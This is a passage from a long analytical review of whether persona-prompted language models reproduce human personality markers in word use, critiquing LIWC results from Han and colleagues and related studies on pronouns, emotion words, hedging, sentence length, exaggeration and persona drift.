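| Tentative words (%), conscientiousness | 1.3 in all four | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Words per sentence, openness | 15.7 to 18.0 | 14.0 to 14.7 |
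| Words per sentence, extraversion | 15.5 to 17.6 | 14.0 to 14.5 |

### Problems with the figures

Han and colleagues give no standard deviations for these averages, so readers cannot calculate Cohen's *d* or check whether a difference is larger than expected by chance.

The word rates also barely change from one setting to another. Positive emotion words made up 10.3% or 10.4% of agreeable agents' words in all four settings, which included a friendly chat and an angry dispute. People's word use depends much more on the situation. For example, the students in Tuck and colleagues' experiment used "I" clearly more often in sad stories than in happy ones.

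The rates vary even less across settings than expected from chance alone. If the conscientious agents wrote 2,000 words per setting (ten dialogues of 200 words), a rate of 1.3% tentative words would be 26 words, and chance alone would typically change that count by about 5, or a quarter of a percentage point. Yet the reported rate is 1.3% in every setting. The agents would have had to write about 52,000 words per setting for chance variation to shrink to 0.05 percentage points.

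Some of the rarer categories look odd too. Careless agents swore at a rate of exactly 1.0% in every setting, including when comforting someone. Sexual words made up 0.9% or 1.0% of the extraverted and introverted agents' text, even when they discussed which paintings to save. The agents may have written far more than seems likely, or the averages may reflect a processing step that the paper doesn't describe.

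Han and colleagues suggest that LIWC shows little variation across settings because each trait has its own set of word categories. That explains why the categories can't be used to compare traits with each other, but not why the rate of a single category stays the same in four different conversations. Their other measures did vary. When another language model rated the agents' personalities, the differences between high and low agents were largest in small talk and the museum fire, and smaller in the refund dispute and comforting. (The rating instructions described neuroticism as "anxious, moody, insecure", the same adjectives as the persona prompt, so the ratings partly test whether the judge recognizes the instruction.)

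The paper's comparison with people also overstates the agreement. Even with generous readings of the neuroticism and sentence-length rows, the agents match the self-report results in the meta-analysis *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* in 14 of the table's 17 rows and the observer results in 16, not in all 17 as claimed. For example, conscientious agents used fewer pronouns and more words about thinking. Observers associate both with conscientiousness, but the self-report correlations are .00 and −.03.

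It is also unclear how they chose the rows. They say they kept only categories that correlated significantly with a trait in the meta-analysis, but the extraversion rows leave out social words, tentative words and positive emotion words, which are among that trait's best markers in people. Perfect agreement is weaker evidence in a selected set of rows than in a complete one.

### "I"

People high in neuroticism use "I" slightly more, and readers expect this. The agents seem at first to do the reverse, with about 5% "I" in the column for high neuroticism and about 9% in the column for low.

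The most likely explanation is that the labels are reversed. The paper gives the human direction for "I" and neuroticism as "High < Low", which is true only if "High" means emotionally stable. The meta-analysis reports emotional stability rather than neuroticism, so Han and colleagues seem to have copied its signs without reversing them. If the agents' columns follow the same convention, the anxious agents used "I" about 9% of the time, and the agents showed the same association as humans. If those columns are labelled correctly, the agents did not reproduce the human association for "I", the best-known marker.

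Two other results support the first reading. Han and colleagues also had a model rate the emotional tone of the dialogues, and they describe agents high in neuroticism as more negative, which would be strange if those agents had used far fewer negative emotion words. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-4's neurotic personas used "I" more than its stable ones. Still, only the dialogues could settle the question, so everything below about the anxious agents depends on the first reading being correct.

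The anxious agents also used other pronouns more often. In small talk, pronouns of all kinds made up 23.1% of their words, compared with 16.0% for the calm agents. "I" accounts for 4.0 points of that difference, and words like "you", "it" and "they" account for the other 3.1. The anxious prompt may therefore have produced a more conversational style in general, including more use of "I". People high in neuroticism also use slightly more pronouns overall, so this doesn't necessarily depart from the human pattern.

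In people, the link between "I" and proneness to distress disappears in impersonal tasks. Ranking artworks in the museum fire task is fairly impersonal, so the difference in "I" use between anxious and calm agents should have been much smaller there than in small talk. It was 3.6 points, compared with 4.0 in small talk. If the figures are right, the model made anxious characters use "I" more often whatever they were talking about.

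Han and colleagues report "I" only for neuroticism, and the evidence on other traits is limited. GPT-4's introverted personas used "I" more, unlike introverted people. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) found that agents with higher openness scores used fewer pronouns, as people high in openness do, but that result isn't specific to "I".

### Negative emotion words

Negative emotion words show the clearest match between human and model text. In people, they correlate with neuroticism, low conscientiousness and low agreeableness. They made up 4.1% to 4.3% of the anxious agents' text, compared with 2.5% for the calm agents, and careless agents used more of them than conscientious ones in every setting.

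In people, self-reported neuroticism and low conscientiousness are equally related to negative emotion words (.12 each), but the agents' difference in these words was about twice as large for neuroticism as for conscientiousness. The adjectives may explain this, since "anxious" and "moody" describe emotions while "careless" and "lazy" don't.

Anger words account for only about a quarter of the difference between careless and conscientious agents. In people, low conscientiousness is linked more strongly to anger words (.10) than to anxiety words (.04) or sadness words (.03). The model may have written its careless characters as unhappy or apologetic, whereas careless people are more often irritable. This is a guess, because Han and colleagues don't report anxiety or sadness words.

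*LLM Agents in Interaction* compared a "creative" persona with an "analytical" one. A simple classifier using their LIWC counts could distinguish them 98.5% of the time, and the creative agents used fewer negative emotion words. Among people, openness is unrelated to negative emotion words (.01), though observers rate writers who use them as slightly less open (−.09). The creative agents' lower use of these words therefore fits readers' impressions of openness better than it fits how open people write. But the two personas may differ in more than openness, so the result doesn't isolate a single trait.

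More realistic character descriptions seem to produce smaller effects. Wigler and colleagues based theirs on real people's questionnaire scores, most of which are moderate. In GPT-4.1's life stories, emotionality correlated −.23 with positive tone. The tone scores came from models' ratings rather than word counts, but the correlation is about as strong as the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words in recorded speech.

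A model can shift its word use in the right direction and still use too few or too many of these words. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated patients with depression, which trainee therapists can practise with. Seven models played patients whose profiles came from human conversations about depression. Volunteers or actors held some of these conversations, because real therapy sessions are private. The researchers counted depressive words, absolutist words such as "always" and "never", and hesitations.

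The simulated patients used fewer of these markers per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) than the human speakers, but a larger share of their messages contained at least one. Message length could explain this. Suppose a person uses 30 markers per 1,000 words in messages of 15 words, and a model uses 20 per 1,000 in messages of 50 words. If the markers fall at random, about 36% of the person's messages and 63% of the model's will contain one. A trainee reading the simulated conversation would keep noticing signs of depression, even though they make up a smaller part of the text.

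### Hedges

Conscientious people use slightly fewer tentative words, but readers expect them to use more, so these words help show which pattern a model follows.

The conscientious agents used fewer, at 1.3% compared with 1.7% or 1.8% for the careless agents. This is evidence against the idea that models simply reproduce readers' beliefs. However, the same agents' use of pronouns and words about thinking matched those beliefs, so the model doesn't follow either pattern consistently.

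The difference is also small, at about one extra tentative word per 200 words. If each group of agents wrote 2,000 words per setting, the totals over all four settings would be about 104 and 140 tentative words. That difference would be just over twice its standard error, which is statistically significant but not convincing, especially given the other doubts about the table. It might also arise because a model playing someone lazy and unreliable writes "maybe later" or "I guess" to show indifference rather than uncertainty.

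Introverts also use more tentative words than extraverts, but Han and colleagues report tentative words only for conscientiousness, so they omit one of the most useful tests for hedging, the comparison by extraversion.

A persona can also change hedging when it has no assigned personality. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) studied advice about personal relationships from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a small version of Google's Gemma 4. For 12 languages other than English, it compared answers under the prompt "You are a native {Language} speaker" with answers generated in that language. In a check on 100 questions, the persona answers contained more tentative words, and this held when the researchers reworded the persona.

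Part of that difference may come from the change of language. But the difference is still a reason to compare a high-trait persona with a low-trait one, as Han and colleagues did, rather than with a model that has no persona. Otherwise a study might attribute to conscientiousness a change that any persona would have caused.

### Sentence length

Open agents wrote longer sentences than closed-minded ones, and extraverted agents wrote longer sentences than introverted ones. The differences ranged from 1.2 words for openness in the refund dispute to 4.0 words for openness in small talk. Sentence length depended on the setting, unlike the word rates.

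Han and colleagues count both results as matches with human data, but they seem to rely on the meta-analysis's figures for total word count, which correlates .07 with openness and .03 with extraversion. Someone can write a lot in short sentences, so total word count can't confirm a finding about sentence length. For extraversion, the little human evidence on sentence length points the other way, toward shorter sentences.

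The agents' task may explain the extraversion result. Talkative people differ from others mostly in how often they talk. An agent that has to answer three questions can't start extra conversations, so it can seem talkative only by making its answers longer, perhaps by adding clauses to each sentence.

Results on sentence length conflict. In *PersonaLLM*, GPT-4 personas high in openness also wrote longer sentences, but Wigler and colleagues found that sentence length in GPT-4.1's life stories was almost unrelated to any trait. Vocabulary variety was the only structural feature related to a trait, and it correlated .36 with openness. Impressions of content were far more strongly related to personality. For example, how vulnerable the narrator seemed correlated .74 with emotionality.

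GPT-4.1 also gave nearly everyone the same sentence length. Wigler and colleagues found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.075 in the stories and 1.066 in the same people's real conversations. For an average sentence of 15 words, the typical difference between people would be about 1 word in the stories and 16 in the conversations.

Some of that contrast is unavoidable, because averages from an 8,000-word story are steadier than averages from three-minute chats, and transcribers have to decide where spoken sentences end. Even so, a feature that hardly varies can't reveal much about personality. Han and colleagues' extreme one-trait prompts may be strong enough to change sentence length where realistic descriptions aren't.

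### Models without a persona

Persona prompts change a style that already differs from human writing. Han and colleagues' partner agent had no assigned personality and could have served as a baseline, but they don't report its word rates, so it's impossible to tell whether the anxious prompt raised the rate of "I", the calm prompt lowered it, or both.

Models probably use few first-person pronouns by default. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found about 50% fewer pronouns in essays people wrote with language models than in essays people wrote on their own. The paper interprets this as a shift away from arguments based on personal experience, but the figure covers all pronouns, not just first-person ones.

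Two larger comparisons indirectly support the same conclusion. They use the linguist Douglas Biber's finding that many features of English tend to occur together. "Involved" text, such as conversation, has many pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs like "believe", while "informational" text has more nouns and longer words.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts and asked them to continue in the same style. Most models shifted toward informational writing. The human texts also shifted that way as they went on, so the researchers compared the models' shift with the human one. Some models stayed very close to the original style.

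In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a description of a situation instead of a text to continue. When asked for a casual conversation, all seven produced text that was less involved than real conversation. They also used longer words than people did in all five kinds of text tested, including fiction and news. This matters for openness because long words are one of its markers in people, and a model may overuse them before it is assigned any personality.

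Mehl's estimate of everyday speech implies that about 9% of an average person's words are first-person singular pronouns. The anxious agents used them at almost exactly that rate, while the calm agents used them far less, at 5%. If models use few of these pronouns by default, the anxious prompt may have done little more than raise the rate to an ordinary human level.

How much models **hedge** by default depends on the model and on which words researchers count. *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (2024) had four models act as therapists, without assigning them traits. The table compares their LIWC results with those of human therapists in high-quality and low-quality sessions.

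| Therapist | Tentative words (%) | Negative emotion words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 2.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.56 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.45 | 0.46 |
| Human, high-quality sessions | 4.01 | 0.56 |
| Human, low-quality sessions | 3.19 | 0.47 |

All four models hedged less than the human therapists, who often used words like "if" and "or". Two of the models used more negative emotion words than the therapists, and the other two used about as many.

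For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) had language models continue several thousand human texts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini used more downtoners (words like "barely" and "nearly") than people did, while every version of Llama 3 used fewer. Default hedging can therefore depend on who made the model, and a study that counts only "maybe" and "perhaps" may miss the difference.

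Default **sentence length** is harder to determine because Biber's features include word length but not sentence length. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Such clauses can extend a sentence or join what would otherwise be separate short sentences, so we can't infer average sentence length from their rate.

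Much of this default style seems to come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 models without this training used most features at rates close to those in human text. Larger models did not match human text more closely than smaller ones. Untuned models don't reliably follow prompts, so persona studies almost always use instruction-tuned ones. The personas therefore start from the less human style.

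The table below compares the directions for the four markers.

| Marker | Direction in people | Direction in models with personas | Quality of the model evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | More with neuroticism; unrelated to extraversion | More with neuroticism; also more with introversion in GPT-4 | Moderate. Two studies agree, but only if the labels in Han and colleagues' table are reversed. |
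| Negative emotion words | More with neuroticism, low conscientiousness and low agreeableness | More with neuroticism and low conscientiousness | Fairly good for neuroticism, where several models agree. Weaker for conscientiousness. |
| Tentative words | Slightly fewer with conscientiousness and extraversion, though readers expect more with conscientiousness | Fewer with conscientiousness | Weak. One study of an unnamed model, with no measure of spread. |
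| Words per sentence | No reliable estimate; possibly fewer with extraversion | More with openness and extraversion in one study; unrelated to traits in GPT-4.1's life stories | Weak. The studies conflict, and there is no human benchmark. |

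## Are the differences in model text exaggerated or copied from the prompt?

Anxious people use "I" slightly more than calm people. Assuming the labels in Han and colleagues' table are reversed, their anxious agents used it much more than their calm ones. We can compare the two differences by measuring both against how much the rate of "I" typically varies between human texts.

Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues (2015), in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015*, provide that figure for the LIWC version that Han and colleagues cite. They analyzed 231 million words from blogs, novels, newspaper articles, tweets, recorded speech and experiments in which people wrote about emotional topics. First-person singular pronouns made up 4.99% of the words in an average genre, and the standard deviation within a genre averaged 2.46 percentage points. The gap between anxious and calm agents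 was 3.5 to 4.0 points, depending on the conversation. In human units, that is

3.5 / 2.46 = 1.4 to 4.0 / 2.46 = 1.6

The human correlation of .10 implies a *d* of 0.2, so the gap between anxious and calm agents is seven or eight times as large. If the agents varied as much as human texts do, a randomly chosen anxious agent would use "I" more than a randomly chosen calm one about 86% of the time, compared with 56% for people. Even if human dialogues varied twice as much as the texts in the norms, the agents' *d* would be 0.7 to 0.8.

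The same calculation works for other markers.

| Marker and trait | Gap between agents (points) | Gap in human standard deviations | Human *d* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", neuroticism | 3.5 to 4.0 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 0.20 | 7 to 8 |
| Negative emotion words, neuroticism | 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.24 | 6 to 7 |
| Negative emotion words, conscientiousness | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.24 | 2 to 4 |
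| Tentative words, conscientiousness | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.12 | 3 to 4 |
| Positive emotion words, agreeableness | 5.6 to 5.7 | 3.4 to 3.5 | 0.20 | 17 |

The exaggeration is very uneven. Positive emotion words made up about 10.3% of the agreeable agents' text, nearly twice the 5.5% that Pennebaker and colleagues found in tweets, which had the highest average of their six genres. Han and colleagues' figures have other problems, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but only very large errors could bring them all down to 1.

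*PersonaLLM* gives some support for the result on "I". Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of .36 between the use of "I" in GPT-4's stories and the personas' neuroticism scores, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.8. This *d* is based on the spread among GPT-4's own stories, so if they vary less than human stories do, it would be smaller when calculated with the human spread.

### Matching trait levels

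Some of the gap is legitimate, because the prompts describe more extreme people than the human *d* of 0.2 does. If the characters are *k* standard deviations above and below the average, the expected gap is

gap = 2 × *k* × *r*

where *r* is the human correlation. Suppose that neuroticism scores on a five-point questionnaire average 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. A person who gives the most anxious possible answer to every item is then 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The gap in "I" between that person and the calmest possible one should be 2 × 2.5 × .10, or 0.5. To get a gap of 1.4 to 1.6, the characters would have to be seven or eight standard deviations from the average, which the questionnaire can't even record.

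Extreme prompts therefore explain about a third of the gap in "I", assuming that the use of "I" rises steadily with neuroticism. If it rises sharply only among extremely anxious people, the prompts could explain more. Extreme prompts may explain most of the gap in negative emotion words. The correlation of .23 in recorded speech would produce a gap of about 1.2 between the two extreme people, compared with the agents' gap of 1.5 to 1.7.

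Questionnaire answers also indicate how extreme the personas are. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them complete the Big Five Inventory. The *d* between high and low personas, averaged over the five traits, ranged from 1.1 to 13.7 across models. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between human groups.

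That contrast overstates how much the models exaggerate, because it compares personas chosen for their personality with groups of people who weren't. If researchers sorted people into thirds by their score on a trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by a *d* of about 4.1, assuming a bell curve. Two of the models are almost exactly at that value, one is well below it, and five are above it, with values from 7.7 to 13.7. Most of the models do exaggerate, but by a factor of two or three rather than 20 or more.

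A fair comparison would give the personas the same spread of traits as a real group of people. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* came close to this by generating texts using trait levels drawn from a distribution fitted to about a million people's questionnaire answers, but it left the analysis of those texts for later.

Such a comparison works only if models can portray characters with moderate traits. The researchers also tested this with four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Each prompt set one trait at a level from 1 to 5 and defined the two ends of the scale. When a model failed to portray a middle level, its text usually came across as high or low in that trait. If a model leaned toward one end of a trait, its middle-level texts tended to lean the same way. Most of the models wrote calm characters even when the prompt asked for high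 neuroticism.

Graded prompts may still work despite this result. GPT-4o judged the levels, and its neuroticism ratings differed from the human annotators' by an average of 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The prompts also gave the levels only as numbers. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* used phrases such as "a bit" and "extremely" for its nine levels, and found much better agreement between the prompted level and the text.

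The advice to use simple high and low labels is sensible for a writer who wants a recognizable character, but two labels let a researcher measure only one difference. With five or nine levels, the researcher can see whether the use of "I" rises gradually, as it would if the model treated neuroticism as a matter of degree, or jumps as soon as the prompt mentions anxiety.

### Words copied from the prompt

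Han and colleagues' prompt for high neuroticism used the words "anxious, moody, insecure, self-conscious, vulnerable, easily stressed". Several of these words are probably on LIWC's negative emotion list, so an agent could raise its score by repeating its instructions.

In 200 words of dialogue, a gap of 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points is three or four words. An agent could produce that gap by repeating words from its prompt, saying "anxious" twice and "stressed" twice, without otherwise resembling an anxious person. Repetition less easily explains the gap in positive emotion words between agreeable and disagreeable agents. That gap is about 11 words in every 200, and the prompt for high agreeableness has only six adjectives, including "kind" and "warm".

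*PersonaLLM* shows that models repeat their instructions even when told not to. A trait label appeared in 96.56% of GPT-3.5's stories and 31.87% of GPT-4's. Jiang and colleagues searched for nine labels or word stems, such as "introver" and "neuroti". This search misses a narrator who claims to be "outgoing" and counts one who calls someone else an extrovert.

The researchers used the search to keep such stories away from the human judges, but at least one got through. The narrator of the story chosen to illustrate low openness calls a neighbor "an extrovert" in the printed opening. A judge could have used that word as a clue that the narrator is introverted.

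Trait labels can't directly explain many of *PersonaLLM*'s LIWC results, because one word is only about 0.1% of an 800-word story. But the labels may be a sign of a broader pattern, since a narrator who begins a sentence with "As an introvert" is explaining a personality and will probably use other words that people use to explain it.

*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* provides the best estimate of copying. Eight annotators read 288 short texts and highlighted the words and phrases that suggested a trait. The researchers found that 16% of the linguistic patterns in the highlighted vocabulary came from the prompts.

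Some of that 16% isn't really copying, because the prompts defined each trait in ordinary language. Anyone writing about a conscientious person might use "organized" without having seen it in a definition. But text from Claude 3 Haiku sometimes stated the trait outright, and the researchers masked or removed those statements, so the figure for unedited text could be higher. The figure also counts only words that appear in the prompt, which leaves out paraphrases such as "worried" for "anxious".

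Most of the vocabulary must therefore come from what the model already associates with the trait. *PersonaLLM* supports this, because its prompts used only the word "neurotic", and GPT-4 responded with more words about worry and fear. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) describes a persona prompt as a "semantic trigger" that makes a model retrieve the vocabulary statistically associated with the trait. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence is that questionnaire scores rose and fell as instructed, which doesn't show where the words came from.

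### Is "I" a cleaner test?

None of Han and colleagues' adjectives describes using "I" more often. The closest is "self-conscious", which describes attention to oneself but not pronoun use. A difference in the rate of "I" is therefore better evidence that a model has learned how anxious people write, or how other writers portray them.

Copying could still raise the rate of "I" indirectly, because an agent that repeats "anxious" will often say "I'm anxious". But the agents' gap in negative emotion words was less than half as large as their gap in "I". Even if every extra negative emotion word came with an extra "I", that would explain less than half of the gap in "I".

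Topic is a more serious problem, because a model told to play an anxious character may simply write about the character's troubles. In the norms from Pennebaker and colleagues, first-person singular pronouns make up 0.63% of newspaper text and 8.66% of text by ordinary people whom researchers had asked to write about something deeply emotional. The anxious agents' rate was about the same as in the emotional writing, at 8.6% to 9.2%.

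In the experiment by Tuck and colleagues, the assigned topic alone changed the rate of "I" by 2.2 points, more than half of the agents' gap. Topic and indirect copying overlap, so we can't simply add their effects, but together they might leave little of the gap to be explained by a learned habit of saying "I".

Differences in topic can't explain why the gap was almost as large in the museum fire conversations as in small talk, unless the agents kept changing the subject.

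### Stereotypes and caricature

If models learn to play anxious characters from fiction, the markers of anxiety in their text should be about as strong as readers expect, rather than as strong as they are in real people's language. Observers' ratings of neuroticism correlate .29 with the use of "I", almost three times the correlation for self-reports. For two characters at opposite ends of the questionnaire scale, the formula above gives a gap in the use of "I" of 2 × 2.5 × .29, or about 1.5.

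That is almost exactly the gap between the agents. Readers' expectations and extreme prompts would therefore be enough to explain the gap together, but not separately. The match could be due to chance, because the confidence interval for the observers' correlation (.10 to .49) allows gaps from 0.5 to about 2.5.

This explanation works less well for other markers. Even the strongest correlation between observers' ratings and any word category, .39, predicts a gap of just under 2, but the gap in positive emotion words between agreeable and disagreeable agents was about 3.5. Readers also expect conscientious people to use more tentative words, but conscientious agents used fewer.

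Sample texts give some qualitative evidence of stereotypes. In one set of status updates from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, a very introverted character mentions depression medication and says that loud people make them "even more anxious", although the instruction concerned only introversion. The matching extraverted character has a hangover and several girlfriends, and has to be kept from punching a manager.

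In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a way to measure caricature, which they define as a portrayal that is recognizably different from the default and exaggerates the features that make it recognizable. They tested GPT-4 with 15 kinds of people, defined by race, gender, age or politics, and had it write 100 comments or answers for each combination of person and topic.

To measure exaggeration, they first collected two reference sets. In one, an unspecified "person" wrote about a topic, such as cars. In the other, a specified person wrote with no topic at all. The words that distinguish the two sets define a line, and every other text falls somewhere along it:

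exaggeration = (position of text − position of topic-only texts) / (position of persona-only texts − position of topic-only texts)

A score of 0 means the text is as focused on its topic as the comments GPT-4 wrote as an unspecified person. A score of 1 means it reads as if GPT-4 had ignored the topic and written about the persona. For example, when GPT-4 commented on computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, it wrote mainly about identity.

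Broad, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature, and narrower ones produced less. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this by testing health topics at five levels of specificity. A persona study that asks for "a personal story", as *PersonaLLM* did, is close to the worst case, because the model has little to write about except the persona.

A low exaggeration score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The women GPT-4 portrayed had low scores, but one of them wrote enthusiastically about her new vacuum cleaner. The study didn't test personality traits, but its method would be easy to apply to them. Researchers could check whether an anxious character's comment on cars is mostly about cars or about anxiety.

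### Low variety

Model texts can also look exaggerated because they are too similar to one another. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse. In their questionnaire data, the personas of seven of the eight models clustered more tightly than real people did. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained on literary characters, answered 83.7% of the items with a neutral 3. Creating more personas didn't fix the problem.

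Low variety within each group makes even a small difference between two groups easy to detect. This could explain the near-perfect separation of creative from analytical agents in *LLM Agents in Interaction* and some of the very large *d* values on questionnaires.

It can't explain the gap of 1.4 to 1.6 in the use of "I", because that calculation divides by the spread among human texts, not the spread among the agents' texts.

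Not every kind of model text lacks variety. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and measured seven features of the language. Differences between personas accounted for only 17% to 51% of the variation, depending on the model, and the rest was among introductions by the same persona. A persona prompt evidently doesn't fix every aspect of style. But these percentages don't show whether the total variation was as large as it would be among people.

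### When exaggeration is useful

A user who asks for an anxious character may want one who is obviously anxious. Markers as small as those in human language would be nearly invisible, since a *d* of 0.2 in the use of "I" is about one extra "I" in every 200 words. Novelists and actors exaggerate traits for the same reason. Even in *PersonaLLM*, where the characters were as extreme as the labels allowed, individual readers were close to chance at recognizing neuroticism.

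This is a good defense for games and fiction, up to a point. One of Jiang and colleagues' judges, who didn't know that an AI had written the stories, commented, "This person must have taken drugs lol."

Exaggeration is hard to defend when the model stands in for real people. A company that tests a product on simulated customers needs them to have the same range of personalities as its real customers, and a trainee therapist who practices on exaggerated patients may learn to expect signs that real patients rarely show. Even a user who wants an anxious character doesn't necessarily want every marker of anxiety exaggerated, since a character can worry constantly about a missed train and still use "I" at an ordinary rate.

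### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that the gap will respond to a different change in the experiment.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Prediction if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Have every character describe the same event | The gap in "I" shrinks |
| Copying | Leave the prompt's words out of the count, or replace them with synonyms | The gap in negative emotion words shrinks, or the copied words change with the prompt |
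| Extreme prompts | Use graded levels with the same distribution as in people | The gap falls to the human size |
| Stereotypes | Use the same graded levels, and compare the results with both self-reports and observers' ratings | The markers remain as strong as readers expect |

The shared event should be specific, such as missing the last train home, because broad topics encourage caricature. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* varied the agent's role (chatting, selling or buying) and its style of expression. A test of word use should keep role and style fixed too, and include characters with no assigned trait as a baseline.

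If researchers exclude the prompt's words, such as "anxious", when counting words in the model's text, they must also exclude them from the human text, or they will remove a real marker from one side only. They can avoid this problem by varying the prompt's words instead. Half of the prompts could say "anxious" and "moody", and the other half "apprehensive" and "temperamental". If the model's characters use "moody" only when it appears in the prompt, they are copying it.

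A more thorough solution is to describe the character without adjectives. The prompt could list questionnaire answers or describe behavior, such as checking the front door three times before leaving. But behavior can suggest a topic, so the character may write about doors. Having every character write about the missed train would limit this, and the researchers could vary the behavior to see whether the rate of "I" stays the same. They would also need people with known trait scores to write about the same event, because they can't tell whether the model's gap is exaggerated without measuring the human gap on the same task.

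## Do the markers last in conversation, and do they appear when a trait is trained in?

Most of the personas so far wrote alone or talked with a partner that had no assigned personality. In real use, the other person has a style too, and everything they write becomes part of the text the model continues. A model that starts copying its partner's wording could lose the markers of its assigned personality.

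### One story from a partner

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Ivar Frisch and Mario Giulianelli tested whether the markers last in conversation, using the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They told the "creative" agents to be extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" agents to be the opposite on all five traits. Each agent wrote a personal story of about 800 words, either alone or after reading a story by an agent with the opposite profile. The researchers then used a simple classifier to try to tell the two profiles apart from the LIWC counts alone.

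The classifier correctly labeled 98.5% of the stories that agents wrote alone, but only 66.15% of those they wrote after reading a partner's. These percentages are consistent with 128 and 86 correct out of 130 stories, where guessing would get about 65 right.

Creative agents writing alone used more positive emotion words and inclusive words such as "with", and fewer negative emotion words and discrepancy words such as "should". After reading an analytical agent's story, they used more negative emotion, sadness and discrepancy words than before. The table gives the correlations between word use and the agents' extraversion scores from a questionnaire they answered before writing.

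| Words | Writing alone | After reading a partner's story |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | .70 | −.23 |
| Anger | −.66 | .27 |
| Inclusive | .64 | −.07 |
| Discrepancies | −.62 | .36 |
| Tentative | −.59 | .23 |

Frisch and Giulianelli describe the correlations after interaction as weaker and closer to zero. They are, but 24 of the 25 they list for the five traits also changed sign. A simple equation shows what that implies. Code a creative profile as 1 and an analytical one as −1, and suppose that

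word rate = average + *a* × own profile + *b* × partner's profile

Every partner had the opposite profile, so the equation reduces to average + (*a* − *b*) × own profile. The sign can reverse only if *b* is larger than *a*, that is, if the story an agent had just read influenced its words more than its own instructions did.

Frisch and Giulianelli trained a new classifier on the new stories, so it could have learned to recognize creative agents partly by their gloomier vocabulary. The 66% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the original difference remained.

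The prompt may have encouraged copying, because it repeated the request for a personal story and then added "Last response to question is", followed by the partner's story. GPT-3.5 may have treated that story as a model answer, or chosen a similar subject. Pairs with the same profile would help separate *a* from *b*, but the paper reports only pairs with opposite profiles.

The creative agents adapted more than the analytical ones. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents resisted because their prompt made them closed to experience. The prompt also made them antagonistic, which would explain the result equally well. The two profiles differ on every trait, so no word difference can be attributed to a single trait. The correlations with extraversion, for example, may be due to agreeableness.

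Neuroticism is a special case because the instruction hardly worked. The creative agents, who were told to be neurotic, averaged about 2 out of 5 on the neuroticism items, only slightly above the analytical agents. That may be why the creative agents wrote the more cheerful stories.

Questionnaire answers and word use also changed separately. The creative agents' questionnaire scores stayed almost the same after they read and answered a partner's story, even though their vocabulary had changed more. The analytical agents' scores changed after they had only written a story alone, so a persona can evidently drift without a partner. Their average conscientiousness score rose from 2.0 to 3.6, which is above the neutral point, even though they had been instructed to be unconscientious.

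### Do people do this too?

People also adapt to their conversation partners. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that speakers in a dialogue come to use the same words and sentence structures, largely without trying, because hearing an expression makes it easier to produce.

Human markers still appear in recordings of everyday speech despite this adaptation, so they last at least on average. But the people recorded talked with many partners, whose influences would mostly cancel out. Within a single conversation, a partner could easily affect a person's wording more than the person's own traits do. In Tuck and colleagues' experiment, for example, the assigned topic affected the use of "I" far more than neuroticism usually does. So an anxious person answering a cheerful story may well say "I" less than a calm person answering a sad one.

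A reversed sign after one exchange may therefore be consistent with human behavior. The size of the change looks less human, because GPT-3.5's markers were very large when it wrote alone and reversed after it read one story. To compare GPT-3.5 with people properly, researchers would need people with known traits to read the same stories before writing their own.

### Longer conversations

A single exchange can't show whether markers fade gradually. Han and colleagues' agents kept their markers through several kinds of dialogue with a neutral partner, although a personality classifier distinguished high from low trait levels best in small talk and less well in the refund dispute and museum fire scenarios.

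Other research suggests that personas do weaken over time. *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bhandari and colleagues in which models had trouble keeping a persona coherent in extended conversations. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work in which models became more sensitive to context as a conversation went on and failed to form a stable personality. Both findings concern personas as a whole, and a character could become less coherent while still saying "I" at the same rate.

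Counting words turn by turn, with different partners, would show whether and why each marker fades. If a marker fades even with a neutral partner, the model is following its instructions less closely, but if it fades only with a partner who has the opposite trait, the model is adapting to that partner.

### Building training data from Facebook posts

Training could make a trait last longer than prompting does, because training changes the model itself. It could also make the markers more realistic if the training examples come from people who have the trait. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tried to build such examples in three steps.

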